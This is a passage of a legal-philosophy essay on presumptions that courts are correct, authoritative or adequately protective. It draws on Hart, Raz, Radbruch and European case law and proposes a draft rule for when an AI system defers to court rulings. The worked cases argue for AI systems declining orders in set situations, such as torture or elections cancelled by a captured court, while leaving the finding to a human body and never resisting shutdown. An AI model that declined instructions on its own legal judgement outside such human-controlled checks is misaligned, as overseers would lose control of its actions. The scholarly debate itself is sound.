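| Excess of power (*Honeywell*, PSPP) | Manifest excess that shifts powers significantly away from the states | Treaty text and legal reasoning, after Luxembourg has answered | In Germany, only the Constitutional Court; the Court of Justice denies it this power | The act has no effect in Germany, and German authorities may not take part in it |
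| Untouchable principle (order of 15 December 2015) | Violation of human dignity or another unamendable principle in the case at hand | Detailed account of what will happen to this person | In Germany, only the Constitutional Court; the Court of Justice denies it this power | German authorities may not carry out the measure in this case |
| Systemic failure plus individual risk (*Aranyosi*, *LM*) | Systemic or general deficiencies, and a real risk to this person | Reliable reports and judgments, then information from the other state | The court asked to surrender the person | The judge postpones the surrender and may end the procedure; trust continues in other cases |
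| No lawful court (*Ástráðsson*, *Xero Flor*, C-448/23) | Manifest violation of a fundamental appointment rule, without an effective domestic remedy (Strasbourg's test) | Appointment records and earlier rulings of national courts | Strasbourg, Luxembourg, and national judges applying Union law | The state has violated the Convention or Union law; judges may have to treat the ruling as void |

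## What is presumed about a court: correctness, authority or adequate protection

Lawyers sometimes speak of a presumption that courts decide correctly, which can mean three things: that a ruling is probably right (correctness), that it binds people whether or not it is right (authority), or that the court protects rights well enough for others to accept its rulings without rechecking them (adequate protection). The European courts' equivalent protection is one version of the third. All three claims are usually true of the same ruling, so people only need to distinguish them when one of them is false.

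### One ruling and three discoveries

Suppose a constitutional court rules, by five votes to four, that the police may inspect public libraries' lending records without a warrant. The police then ask a town library who has borrowed a certain chemistry book, and the librarian must decide whether to tell them.

A law professor discovers that the majority relied on a section of the library statute that parliament had repealed two years earlier. The ruling is probably wrong, but it still binds the library until the court or parliament changes it. One oversight is also poor evidence that the court generally neglects people's rights.

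Suppose instead that the reasoning is excellent, but one of the five judges in the majority had reached the retirement age a month before the vote. The ruling may well state the law correctly, and the court's record is still good. But the deciding vote came from someone who was no longer a judge, so opponents have a strong argument that the ruling isn't binding.

Or suppose the reasoning is sound and the court was properly constituted, but a newspaper reviews the court's privacy cases and finds that it has dismissed every complaint against the police for six years, usually without letting the complainant see the evidence. This ruling may still be right, and a lawyer would probably still advise the librarian that it binds her. The finding matters most to anyone who has the power to recheck the court's work but has so far chosen not to, such as an international court.

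An AI system that manages the library's records and has been instructed to presume that courts are right could not tell from that instruction which of these discoveries should change its behavior.

### A rule for acting before the facts are in

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's influential *On Presumption* (1983) describes a presumption as a guide for someone who has to act before finding out the truth. It has the form: if P is the case, proceed as if Q were true, unless you have sufficient reason to believe that Q is false. Many legal systems, for instance, presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead. A judge can then let the heirs inherit the person's house without being convinced that the owner has died, but must reconsider if the owner turns up alive.

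Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, likewise describes courts' presumptions as practical instructions that hold until someone meets a stated burden of proof. Crummey finds presumptions in private life too. If a friend doesn't turn up for coffee, one should probably presume that she forgot, not that she stayed away to humiliate anyone.

Ullmann-Margalit gives several reasons for adopting such a rule. Q may usually be true when P is. One mistake may be worse than the opposite one, which is why courts presume innocence even if most defendants are guilty. Or people may need a default to reach a decision at all. The last two reasons do not depend on probability, so someone can sensibly act on a ruling while doubting that it is correct. The exact wording of Q matters because only evidence against Q rebuts the presumption.

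### What the German and Strasbourg judges presume

In the German order of 1986, P is the justices' finding that the Court of Justice generally protected fundamental rights to an adequate standard, and Q is that it still does. The justices were presuming adequate protection. They never said that the Court of Justice had been right about the preserved mushrooms. If they had presumed its ruling correct, they could hardly have dismissed the importer's complaint about a denied hearing so easily.

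Authority does not explain the order either. The rulings of the Court of Justice already bound German courts in 1974, when the Constitutional Court insisted on reviewing European rules. By 1986, the justices had changed their opinion of how well the Court of Justice protected rights.

The claim about adequate protection still depends partly on correctness. The justices based their finding largely on case law, and nobody can assess how well a court protects rights without thinking some of its judgments right and others wrong. But such an assessment works like an audit, in which the auditor examines a sample once and then accepts new entries without checking each one.

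In *Bosphorus*, the Strasbourg judges presume that the state complied with the Convention in the case before them. This presumption rests on their finding, after examination, that the Union offers equivalent protection, together with the conditions about discretion and the Union's supervisory machinery. Because the presumption concerns a single case, evidence of a manifest deficiency in that case can displace it. *Bosphorus* therefore comes closer than the German order to presuming correctness, but only because the judges presume that the outcome does not breach the Convention. They take no position on whether the Court of Justice interpreted the sanctions regulation well.

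### How a wrong ruling can still bind

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used an imaginary game to explain the difference between a final decision and an infallible one. At first the players keep score themselves, applying the scoring rule as honestly as they can. Then they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final. The scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it, so a ruling can be wrong even though it stands.

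Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so the scorer cannot make a mistake. He thought that people who say "the law is what the courts say it is" confuse the two games. Hart accepted that judges have choices and, as *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out, that courts make new rules at the margins of the old ones, but he denied that this turns all of law into scorer's discretion.

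In *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about when federal courts may re-examine convictions by state courts, Justice Robert Jackson of the United States Supreme Court supposed that a still higher court, if one existed, would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals. He concluded that the justices were "infallible only because we are final". This well-known joke slightly obscures Hart's distinction. If a higher court would find mistakes, then the justices do make them, and finality only means that nobody corrects those mistakes.

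Finality has a limit in Hart's account. Players can tolerate some plainly wrong scores and still be playing the same game. If the scorer errs constantly, or stops trying to apply the rule, they will eventually either reject his scores or find that they are playing a different game, "scorer's discretion". So even the claim of authority depends on the scorer's conduct over many decisions.

Kristan, in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality*, objects that the distinction between finality and infallibility leads to a contradiction, because it would sometimes be legally correct to do what is not legally correct, as when a bailiff carries out a mistaken eviction order. One reply is that the judge had a duty not to make the order, but the bailiff has a duty to carry it out. Kristan considers three solutions and concludes that none of them favours keeping the distinction. It is still useful in practice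 to anyone who defers, since it lets them comply with a ruling and go on arguing that it is wrong.

### Why a ruling should replace one's own reasons

Hart described how final decisions work, but not why anyone should accept them. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz describes the problem as how to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He had first answered it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using the example of two people who ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute.

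Raz's dependence thesis is that the arbitrator should decide on reasons that already apply to the two people, such as what they agreed and who has paid what. His normal justification thesis is that one person normally has authority over another if the second would do better at acting on the reasons that apply to her by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by working out for herself what those reasons require. From these premises Raz draws the pre-emption thesis, that the arbitrator's decision replaces the reasons he was meant to consider. The parties should not add the decision to those reasons and weigh everything again, because it already reflects them and they would be counted twice. And if each party followed the decision only when she agreed with it, she would still be relying on her own judgement.

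Some invented figures illustrate the last step. Suppose a court and a reader of its rulings answer the same hundred yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 75 and both are wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 20, where the court is right on 15 and the reader on 5. The court therefore scores 90 and the reader 80. A reader who overrides the court at every disagreement still scores 80, and one who always defers scores 90. Now suppose that in three of the five disagreements where the court is wrong, its mistake is obvious, like the reliance on a repealed statute. A reader who overrides the court only in those three cases scores 93, more than either would alone.

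Stephen Perry objects in *Second-Order Reasons* (1989) that people in institutions often rely on rules that govern how they treat their reasons without excluding those reasons. For example, a lawyer might give an earlier decision extra weight and still consider the merits. This is probably a more accurate account of how judges treat precedent. But giving extra weight is not much of an alternative for a reader who is not supposed to redo the court's work, because weighing a ruling against the merits requires working out the merits first.

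The normal justification thesis also has a problem when the reader is more accurate than the court. A reader who scored 95 would gain no accuracy by deferring to a court that scored 90, and an AI system might one day read statutes better than most judges. Raz can reply that authority need not rest on accuracy, because people often have reason to follow one common answer, which a court can supply. A more accurate reader cannot supply a common answer just by being right if the people in the dispute have never accepted that reader as their judge.

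Pre-emption covers only the reasons the arbitrator was supposed to consider. Raz allows that the parties may challenge a decision if the arbitrator took a bribe, was drunk during the hearing, or decided before important new evidence turned up. None of these grounds requires them to argue the original dispute again.

### Whether "manifest" means clear or great

Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones, using the example of adding about thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is certainly wrong, so the mistake is clear, though perhaps only a fraction in size. A total that is out by thousands is a great mistake, but it isn't clear if people can find it only by adding everything up again. Raz left open whether a clear mistake deprives a directive of its binding force. He argued that an exception for clear mistakes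 would still let authority do its job, because people can recognise them without repeating the reasoning, whereas an exception for great mistakes would require people to repeat it.

European judges mostly use "manifest" to mean clear, and assess gravity separately. In *Honeywell*, the German judges also required a structurally significant shift of powers, which would have been unnecessary if "manifest" had meant serious. The Strasbourg court likewise asked separately in the Icelandic case whether the broken rule was fundamental. "Manifestly deficient" in *Bosphorus* is more ambiguous, because the judges never defined it. Judge Ress in effect took it to mean clearly deficient, since he would usually have excused errors on new questions. The case of the Romanian prisoner fits his reading, because the French judges' own file contained the figure for his living space.

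A reader who stops deferring whenever a court makes a grave mistake has to reconstruct the argument of every ruling, because a badly wrong ruling can otherwise look exactly like a sound one. Looking only for clear mistakes avoids this work, but it would let a wrong date or a misspelt name rebut the presumption. It is best to look only for clear mistakes and to stop deferring only if they are also grave. The drawback is that grave but hidden mistakes will stand until an appeal or another court exposes them.

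It can also be hard to say to whom a mistake must be clear. Anyone who can add will agree about the missing fraction, but lawyers often feel certain about things that other good lawyers deny. Seven German judges found the Court of Justice's reasoning on bond purchases incomprehensible, while many of their colleagues understood it. A useful check is whether people who like a ruling's outcome would have to admit the mistake. By this check the library ruling is clearly mistaken, because even the police would have to concede that parliament had repealed the section. The bond ruling's defenders had no such point to concede, so it was not clearly mistaken.

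### Obeying the court even when it is wrong

The American legal scholars Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer argue in *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (1997) that officials should defer to the Supreme Court almost unconditionally. They answered their critics in *Defending Judicial Supremacy* (2000). Their argument starts from *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), in which the Court asserted that its readings of the Constitution bind every official in the country.

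Alexander and Schauer argue that a central purpose of law is to settle what people should do when they disagree. The US Constitution limits presidents to two elected terms, and a president who considers this foolish still has to leave. But a constitution settles little if people disagree about its meaning, so someone has to settle that too. If officials should obey a constitution they think morally mistaken, they should for the same reason obey an interpretation they think legally mistaken. They can still criticise it, just as a driver can obey a speed limit while complaining about it. Otherwise, in their view, a police officer could search without a warrant because he disagreed with the case law on searches.

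The hardest case for Alexander and Schauer is *Dred Scott* (1857), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not ban slavery in the territories. Abraham Lincoln refused to accept the decision as universally binding, and they concede that he may have been right to disobey. Sherwin replied in *Ducking Dred Scott* that this concession turns their rule into one consideration among others, which cannot provide the stability they want. Alexander and Schauer answered that those who give commands and those who receive them are in different positions, so the Court was right to demand obedience without exceptions and Lincoln was right to refuse, because he could not hand over his moral judgement to anyone.

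This is a good answer when one person issues a rule and another decides how to respond to it. A developer who writes instructions for an AI system issues the rule and also determines how the system will respond, so the developer has to specify what the system should do in Lincoln's place.

Alexander and Schauer's position is also more conditional than it seems. They prefer the Supreme Court to Congress for settling disputes because the Court is relatively insulated from politics, its members serve for life, it publishes reasons and it tends to follow its own precedents. They acknowledge that whether the Court is more stable than Congress is partly an empirical question. If a government packed the Court with loyalists, most of these advantages would disappear, and so would the reason for letting it have the last word.

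### Every branch its own reader

Paulsen (2018), by contrast, argues in *The President and the Myth of Judicial Supremacy* that the president, Congress and the courts have equal power to interpret the Constitution, so the president may refuse to carry out even a final judgment that he sincerely believes is unconstitutional. Thomas Jefferson pardoned people convicted under the Sedition Act of 1798, although the courts had upheld it. Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the national bank on constitutional grounds that the Supreme Court had rejected. Refusing to carry out a judgment goes further, and the only president Paulsen knows to have done so is Lincoln, who disregarded Chief Justice Taney's ruling that he had unlawfully suspended habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court examine their detention.

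Paulsen argues that no position between these is stable. If the courts' judgments bind the president, and the courts also decide how far their judgments reach, then he is independent only where they allow it. *Judicial Departmentalism* defends a middle position, in which the Supreme Court's readings govern within the judiciary and bind only through the law on judgments, remedies and precedent. A judgment can then settle one dispute without imposing its reasoning on the other branches. Paulsen would question this, because courts usually decide what the law on judgments allows.

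Paulsen admits that a bad president could abuse this power. He replies that one should judge the principle by assuming that officials act in good faith, that a power can exist even if it can be abused, and that courts have abused their power too. He adds that the remedy for abuse is to divide the power of interpretation among institutions that can check one another, for example through impeachment.

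Checks of this kind take time, and meanwhile somebody has to act. *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age* raises the question of what would happen if a president ordered officials to defy a ruling. Each official would have to choose between the president's reading and the court's. Paulsen's main example avoids this difficulty, because he imagines a new Sedition Act that everyone agrees is flagrantly unconstitutional. The courts uphold it anyway, and he faces execution under it. Few people would want the president to carry out that sentence. But the courts' mistake is both clear and grave, so an exception for such mistakes would save Paulsen without inviting every official to reinterpret the Constitution in ordinary cases.

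### When law is too unjust to follow

Gustav Radbruch, a former German justice minister whom the Nazis had dismissed from his law professorship, proposed an exception based on injustice alone. In *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, Radbruch (1946) observed that soldiers had never owed obedience to orders that served criminal purposes, while jurists had accepted "a law is a law" without restriction. He still valued legal certainty, and held that enacted law normally prevails even when it is unjust. But he argued that a statute must give way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable, and that a statute was never law if its makers did not aim at justice and deliberately betrayed equality.

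In Raz's terms, an "intolerable" wrong is a great one. Radbruch conceded that he could not draw that line sharply, but he thought a deliberate betrayal of equality was much easier to recognise. The German Constitutional Court later applied his ideas to an ordinance of November 1941 that took German citizenship from Jews living abroad, a wrong people could recognise without redoing any legal reasoning. *The Symbolic Meaning Of Radbruch's Formula* (2014) reports that the court held the ordinance void from the beginning.

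Hart made the best-known objection to declaring that a Nazi statute was never law. Gross (2021) describes Hart's discussion of a German woman who had denounced her husband to the Nazi authorities for insulting remarks that were illegal under Nazi law. In 1949 a German court had to decide whether to punish her. Hart thought that if the country wanted to punish her, it should openly pass a retrospective law. He argued that judges who declare the old statute was never law conceal a painful choice between letting her go and punishing her for something that was legal at the time.

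Hart's argument is a persuasive answer to the question facing judges in 1949, but it is less useful to the official who had to decide, while the regime was still in power, whether to act on the denunciation. He could not pass a retrospective statute, and Radbruch at least offered him a reason to refuse. Hart's advice to such a person was that a statute can be valid law and still be too wicked to obey. Similarly, a court ruling could keep its legal authority while someone rightly refuses to act on it, but that person would need a moral justification and could not claim that the law permitted the refusal.

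## A rebuttable presumption written for an AI system

An official can decide how to respond to a valid but wicked ruling when it is issued, but an AI system's developers have to settle much of this beforehand, in training and written instructions. Every copy of the system will then behave in roughly the same way. Legal scholars have begun to work out how such systems should obey the law, and their proposals are the natural starting point for a rule about court rulings.

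### Whose reading of the law the system follows

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents for high-stakes settings, such as government, to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. A law-following agent would stay loyal to the person or organisation it works for, but would refuse illegal orders. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and fear that a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny. Lawsuits after the event give little protection against this, because immunity rules often shield officials and the state.

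Older proposals had programmers translate a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current systems can already read statutes and case law with some reliability. They expect future agents to find the applicable law, track changes to it and consult lawyers in hard cases. The agent's own reading therefore governs everyday questions. Law also has established procedures for settling real disputes about its meaning, which O'Keefe and colleagues count as an advantage over morality. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) repeats this point. Those procedures usually end in a court. A government that controls the highest court can get it to declare government orders lawful, and an agent that takes the meaning of the law from that court then has no legal ground for refusing them.

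The report of the workshop, which brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025, mentions that an agent might judge whether an action is legal by predicting what courts would do. It leaves open whether the agent should follow the wording of a law or its purpose. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers this gap serious. A system that follows only the wording may find loopholes, while one that looks for the purpose has to make the same contested moral judgements that obedience to law was meant to avoid. Deference to courts removes part of this difficulty, since the court chooses between the readings and the system doesn't have to.

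Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, comes closest to making courts the measure of what the law means. He admits that people can argue about what makes an interpretation correct, but says that agreement with the Supreme Court must be an important measure in a hierarchy of courts. He also draws on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Boeglin calls this definition controversial, but under it an AI system could learn the law by watching judges.

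Predicting rulings may be a good way to learn the law, but it cannot show when to stop trusting a court. Judges who always side with the ruling party are easier to predict than independent ones. A system that equates law with the likely outcome would therefore follow those judges with more confidence, and would be playing the game Hart called "scorer's discretion". A procedure that O'Keefe sketched in 2022 and Boeglin reproduces has much the same problem. The system refuses what is clearly illegal and goes ahead where there is no legal doubt. In doubtful cases, it asks a human or AI adviser about the likely legal consequences and weighs them against the benefit to its user. A captured court can attach severe consequences to printing an opposition leaflet, which would then weigh against printing it.

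Boeglin answers the objection that law is flawed by arguing that people should then reform the law for everyone instead of giving AI different rules. This is convincing for a clumsy tax code, but much less so where a captured court blocks the elections and lawsuits through which people would bring about the reform. Boeglin also claims that law is politically legitimate only in democratic countries, which is already the beginning of a condition on deference, and he worries that a system might absorb the values of states that embrace racial or religious discrimination.

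Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat the law as a "lower bound" that a safe system has to respect, though respecting it is not enough to make a system safe. They are certain that a well-designed system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about cases such as a tax that harms a minority too weak to defend itself in elections. They warn that if systems could choose which laws to follow, the law would no longer apply equally to everyone and the rule of law might erode. But they think systems that never resist the law or contest an entrenched interpretation could cause even harder problems.

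As one possible check, they suggest aligning systems with the human rights in international law, even where domestic law violates them. They do not give a rule for captured courts. Human rights treaties are about as general as constitutions, so somebody has to interpret them too. The Strasbourg court can do this in Europe, but Asia has no regional human rights court.

Developers have written their own rules for how their models should behave, including Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. According to Kolt and colleagues, the Model Spec requires models to comply with applicable laws and ranks rules through a "chain of command". Claude's original constitution of 2023 included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The revised version, dated 21 January 2026 in Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), does not incorporate such texts but is meant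 to give more guidance on conflicts between values.

A duty to comply with applicable law doesn't resolve a disagreement about what a statute means. A ranking of rules determines which rule takes priority, but a rule about courts has to settle what a disputed law means and whether the people who interpreted it were really judges.

### The draft rule

The following rule is a reconstruction from the European cases, and none of the authors above proposed it.

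1. The system acts on a court's final ruling about the law of the court's own country, without rechecking whether the ruling is right, until another competent court or the legislature changes it.
2. It does so as long as human judges who hold office lawfully and independently make the court's decisions, and the court generally hears both sides, gives reasons and protects basic rights.
3. Either of two tests can rebut the presumption. The general test requires public evidence, which others can check, that the court no longer meets the condition in point 2. The case test requires that the ruling would plainly involve the system in a grave violation of a right on a short published list, such as the ban on torture.
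4. A human body named in advance decides whether a court has failed the general test. Under the case test, the system may suspend its own part in carrying out the ruling, but must refer the matter at once to the same body, which confirms or ends the suspension.
5. Once the presumption is rebutted, the system declines to carry out the ruling. In work that cannot simply stop, it keeps to the last undisputed legal position. It does not substitute its own reading of the law.

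Point 1 covers only questions that a court has answered. This follows the Strasbourg court, which denied France the presumption in *Michaud* because the Luxembourg court had never examined the lawyer's complaint. Where no court has ruled, the system has to read the law as best it can and ask a lawyer when in doubt. The phrase "own country" is ambiguous, a difficulty that Kolt and colleagues describe. It might mean the country where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. The draft applies the law of the place where the action takes effect, so a ruling in one state cannot make a system withhold medical advice from patients in another.

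The presumption also covers only what the law permits or requires. If a court rules that shops may sell spirits online, a system still need not help sell them to someone who appears drunk. A developer can keep stricter rules than the law, since the law sets only a minimum.

Most of the condition in point 2 comes from the German order of 1986 and from the test the Strasbourg court applied to unlawful judicial appointments in Iceland. An outsider can check much of the condition from records. To find out whether a court generally protects rights, an outsider has to read a sample of its judgments, as the German justices did.

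The requirement of human judges is new. Kolt expects AI agents to produce law as well as be subject to it, and Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems could in effect write the rules that govern them. If a busy court signed whatever an AI system drafted, other copies of that system would defer to the system's own output, issued in the court's name. Judges may use such tools, but they must make the decision themselves.

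The list of rights in point 3 has to be short and avoid broad words such as "dignity". It should contain rights that cannot be balanced against other interests, including the rights not to be tortured or enslaved. Good courts reach different answers about privacy and property, so a ruling on these would have to stand unless the court has lost its authority under the general test. The word "plainly" excludes violations that the system can find only by redoing the court's legal reasoning.

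Point 4 gives the system roughly the role the Frankfurt judges had in 1971. They could doubt a European rule and refer it, but only the Constitutional Court could refuse to apply it. The named body should not be the developer alone. Kolt and colleagues already object that companies write the rules for their systems with too little public input, and deciding when a nation's highest court had ceased to be a court would give a company far more power than writing those rules does. The named body also cannot be one that the government under suspicion controls.

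A supervisor might build on existing regulation. Hernandez Delgado compares AI agents with Spanish investment funds, which have no legal personality but need the securities regulator's approval to operate. An authority of this kind could keep a public register of courts that have failed the general test. Governments often appoint regulators too, so it would be safer if several institutions, at least one of them outside the country, each chose some of the authority's members. Where an international court has jurisdiction, the authority could adopt that court's findings.

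### Four possible fallbacks

Suppose a captured court orders the state pension office to stop paying retired judges who have criticised the government. An AI system runs the payments, and the next one is due on Friday.

The system could send the order to the named human body for review and wait. European law has ordinary judges do much the same when they doubt a Union rule. Review gives the other side a chance to explain or correct itself, as the Court of Justice did for the banana importers within weeks. It also keeps the decision with people others can question. But a preliminary reference is slow, and referral alone does not settle what the system should do on Friday.

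Declining to help is quicker. European judges do this when they postpone handing over a prisoner who may face inhuman conditions, and the German court did it when it forbade the Bundesbank to take part in an ultra vires programme. Boeglin describes a similar default in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others: agents who should realise that their instructions have conflicting interpretations ordinarily may not act until they have asked. Refusal works well if the harm requires an action, such as putting a man on a plane, but badly in the pension office, where a system that stops handling the judges' files has given the captured court what it wanted.

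If the system instead kept to the last undisputed legal position, it would keep paying the pensions that were due before the order. Anyone could check that position in the records, and the retired judges could still buy food. The closest European parallel is the Polish turf farm case, in which the Strasbourg court relied on what the Constitutional Tribunal had decided in December 2015, while its lawful judges were still in control. A judge who treats an unlawful court's order as void, as Luxembourg required in *W.Ż.*, also returns to the position before the order. But this fallback freezes the law. The old position may have been unjust, and after five or ten years it may no longer fit the country's circumstances.

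Finally, the system could work out for itself what the constitution guarantees to retired judges and pay them that amount. Of the options, this is the closest to the best-known European cases. When the German Constitutional Court rejected the EU Court of Justice's ruling on bond purchases, it examined the purchases itself, and the European Court of Human Rights examined the reporting duty itself in *Michaud*. This approach can also deal with new situations, for which no earlier position exists.

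But those judges had a legal mandate to decide such questions, after hearing the parties in public proceedings. Boeglin reassures his critics that legal alignment uses the law only to guide a system's own conduct, not to resolve disputes in ways that bind others. A payment system that acted on its own reading would be resolving a dispute in that way, because both the pensioners and the state would be subject to its decision.

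The draft therefore combines the other three fallbacks. The system refers the order, declines to cut off the judges, and continues the old payments while the body decides. It still has to read some law to find the last undisputed position, but looking up what everyone accepted in March is much easier than settling the dispute that began in April.

None of this allows the system to resist people. Officials can still stop the payments by hand or switch the system off. It may not hide files from them, lock them out of the accounts or pretend to comply. Because the fallback limits only the system's own actions, it will sometimes leave the victims of a captured court with very little protection.

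### A ruling with poor reasoning

A country's highest tax court rules that a cargo bicycle with an electric motor is a "motor vehicle", so its owner owes €90 a year. An AI system that prepares tax returns for a courier firm rates the reasoning as poor because the judges ignored a definition elsewhere in the same statute, and most tax lawyers agree.

The system enters the €90. It tells the firm that lawyers dispute the ruling, explains how to object, and can help draft an appeal arguing that the court was wrong.

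The evidence requirement in point 3 settles this case, because disagreement about a definition does not show that the court has lost its independence, and a bicycle tax violates no right on the list. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI models to judges and quotes a description of precedent as sometimes making judges follow decisions "they do not agree with". A system that followed only the rulings it approved of would always be relying on its own judgement, as Raz pointed out about the parties to an arbitration.

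The outcome would be the same even if the mistake were beyond dispute, for instance because parliament had already repealed the tax. A €90 loss is not grave, and the firm can recover it. The system should point out the repeal prominently, since an appeal court would probably correct the mistake as soon as someone mentioned it.

### A sound court and one grave violation

A prison uses an AI system to control its lights, doors and alarms. The police believe that a prisoner knows where a kidnapped child is. The supreme court, whose independence nobody doubts, authorises officers to keep the prisoner awake for six days. The officers instruct the system to leave his lights on and sound an alarm every ten minutes.

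The system keeps the cell on its normal night schedule. It tells the prison governor that it will not carry out the instruction, gives the reason, and refers the order to the named body.

The case test decides this outcome. Forcing someone to stay awake for six days to extract information is torture, and nobody needs to reconstruct the court's argument to recognise that. The court passes the general test, so the system keeps following its other rulings, including the one that put this man in prison. The German judgment about the trial in Florence and the Strasbourg judgment about the prisoner whom France sent to Romania have the same structure.

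The kidnapped child makes this a hard case. Honest judges may have weighed a child's life against a prisoner's suffering, and the system would be refusing to act on their answer. The draft accepts this because the list rules out in advance any weighing of torture against other harms. An exception for urgent cases would also leave little of the ban, since those who order torture nearly always say it is urgent. The refusal has less effect than it seems to, because officers can still bang on the cell door themselves and only other people can stop them.

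If the court had instead authorised the police to read the prisoner's letters, the system would have opened the electronic mailbox. Privacy can be balanced against other interests, and the draft leaves that balancing to the court even if the system would have struck a different balance.

### A refilled court that cancels an election

In March a ruling party dismisses five of the nine judges on the constitutional court, years before their terms end. Before they leave, the old court rules unanimously that the constitution forbids the dismissals. The party swears in five replacements anyway. In May the new majority cancels the parliamentary election due at the end of June, citing a security threat it does not describe. The election commission uses an AI system to maintain the voter roll and print polling cards.

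The system reports the order to the named body at once. While it waits, it continues normal preparations and takes no step that would be hard to reverse, such as deleting the roll or telling millions of voters to stay at home. The body compares the dates of the dismissals with the judges' terms, reads the old court's ruling, and finds that the court no longer meets the condition. The election date fixed before the cancellation is the last undisputed legal position, so the system keeps preparing for June and refuses to send cancellation notices.

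The outcome of this case depends on how the human body applies the condition that judges hold office lawfully, not on the quality of the May ruling. An excellent opinion about emergency powers would not make the replacements lawful judges. If the old court had issued a terrible opinion, it would still have had to stand unless it failed the case test.

Time is the main difficulty. The Strasbourg court ruled on the Polish Constitutional Tribunal more than five years after parliament elected judges to seats that were already filled, and the Luxembourg court took ten years. A rule that required an international judgment would produce no decision before the end of June. The body must be able to decide within days on evidence that is already public, and the best such evidence is a ruling by the lawful judges. A clever government would replace them before they could rule, leaving the body with only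 the dates and the text of the constitution. These may be enough, since the Icelandic test also depends on whether an appointment manifestly broke the law.

If the commission's own officials order the system to stop printing, it stops. It can still refuse to tell voters that a lawful court has cancelled the election, but it can't hold the election itself once the people in charge have abandoned it.

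### A user with documents

A man asks an AI assistant to find his former wife's new address. The assistant can see from an earlier message that a family court has forbidden him to contact her. He uploads forty pages that appear to show that the government appointed the family judges illegally, including a report on the letterhead of an international commission. He writes that the order is therefore void and that the assistant would be helping a dictatorship by refusing.

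The assistant does not look for the address. It tells him how to challenge the order and where to send his evidence about the court.

Point 4 settles this case because it lets neither the user nor the assistant declare that a court has failed. The assistant therefore does not need to determine during the conversation whether the letterhead is genuine, and there is much less to gain from forging one. If the report is real and the named body has already acted on it, that action will appear in the register without the man's help. If the report is real and new, the body should see it, but the assistant continues to treat the order as binding until the body has decided.

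Even if he were right about the judges, he would gain nothing. The assistant would fall back to the last undisputed legal position, and the law against harassment would still protect his former wife. Someone who wants the assistant to disregard a court usually wants a particular result, so people have less reason to make false claims about courts when the fallback doesn't deliver that result.

### How a court regains deference

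The system never stopped deferring to the supreme court in general during the prison case, so its deference doesn't need to be restored afterward. Its refusal ends when the court or the police withdraw the instruction.

The constitutional court that cancelled the election is in a different position, much like the European Community's between the German orders of 1974 and 1986. The draft rule can copy the German court's move from the first order to the second. Once the named body finds that a court has failed, the presumption stays suspended until the body finds that the court has recovered. After that, critics must bring new evidence to suspend it again.

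In Germany the change took twelve years, partly because the court had to wait for a suitable lawsuit. Users of an AI system may have no lawsuit to bring, and a body that reviews findings only on request might leave an old one in place indefinitely. It should therefore review each suspension on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, and also whenever the court concerned or anyone affected presents substantial new evidence.

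The body should also say in its first decision what would count as recovery, and ask only for what a court and its country can deliver. The German majority of 1974 asked for so much that the judges of 1986 had to reinterpret the condition before they could declare it met. In the election case, recovery might require that the replacements leave, that the lawful judges return or parliament fills their seats under the proper procedure, and that the court then decides several politically sensitive cases without interference. A promise to respect judicial independence would not be enough. The German judges of 1986 relied on the European institutions' joint declaration of 1977 only together with years of judgments.

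A court need not be perfect to regain deference. The German court accepted possible gaps in 1986. If the named body held a returning court to a higher standard than one that had never failed, suspension could become permanent for countries whose courts have ordinary weaknesses. The body could also restore deference in stages. If the court's inheritance rulings become sound long before its election rulings, families should not have to wait for the election rulings to improve before they can get a reliable answer about a will.

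These changes have to reach every copy of the system promptly. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal databases that a system consults as it runs, and note that some technical methods respond faster than others when the law changes, including when a restriction has to be lifted. A court's status belongs in such a database, because if developers trained a model to distrust a particular court, that distrust could outlast the capture by years, and the court's new judges could not appeal against it.

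Once a captured court is restored, some of the rulings it made while captured should stand and others should not. Its cancellation of the election should not become valid just because the court has lawful judges again. But a couple who divorced under a ruling from the same period and have since married other people need that ruling to stand. The restored court is the proper body to decide which rulings stand, and the system should follow its decisions as it would any other ruling.

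## Whether an AI system should judge that a court has failed

Under the draft rule, an AI system that suspects a court no longer deserves deference may report its suspicion and withhold its own work, but a human body makes the finding. Critics could object that this still gives a machine too large a role, or that a system that reads court records faster than any committee shouldn't have to wait for one.

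### The missing mandate

The German Constitutional Court based its 1974 claim on its constitutional office. *So Long as We Are a Constitutional Democracy* (Alter, 2025) quotes the majority's statement that it alone may protect the rights in the Basic Law, and that "No other court can deprive it of this duty imposed by constitutional law." The constitution created the court, parliament elects its justices, and they publish reasons under their own names. An AI system has no such office, since a company trained it, nobody elected it, and no constitution gives it the duty to protect rights.

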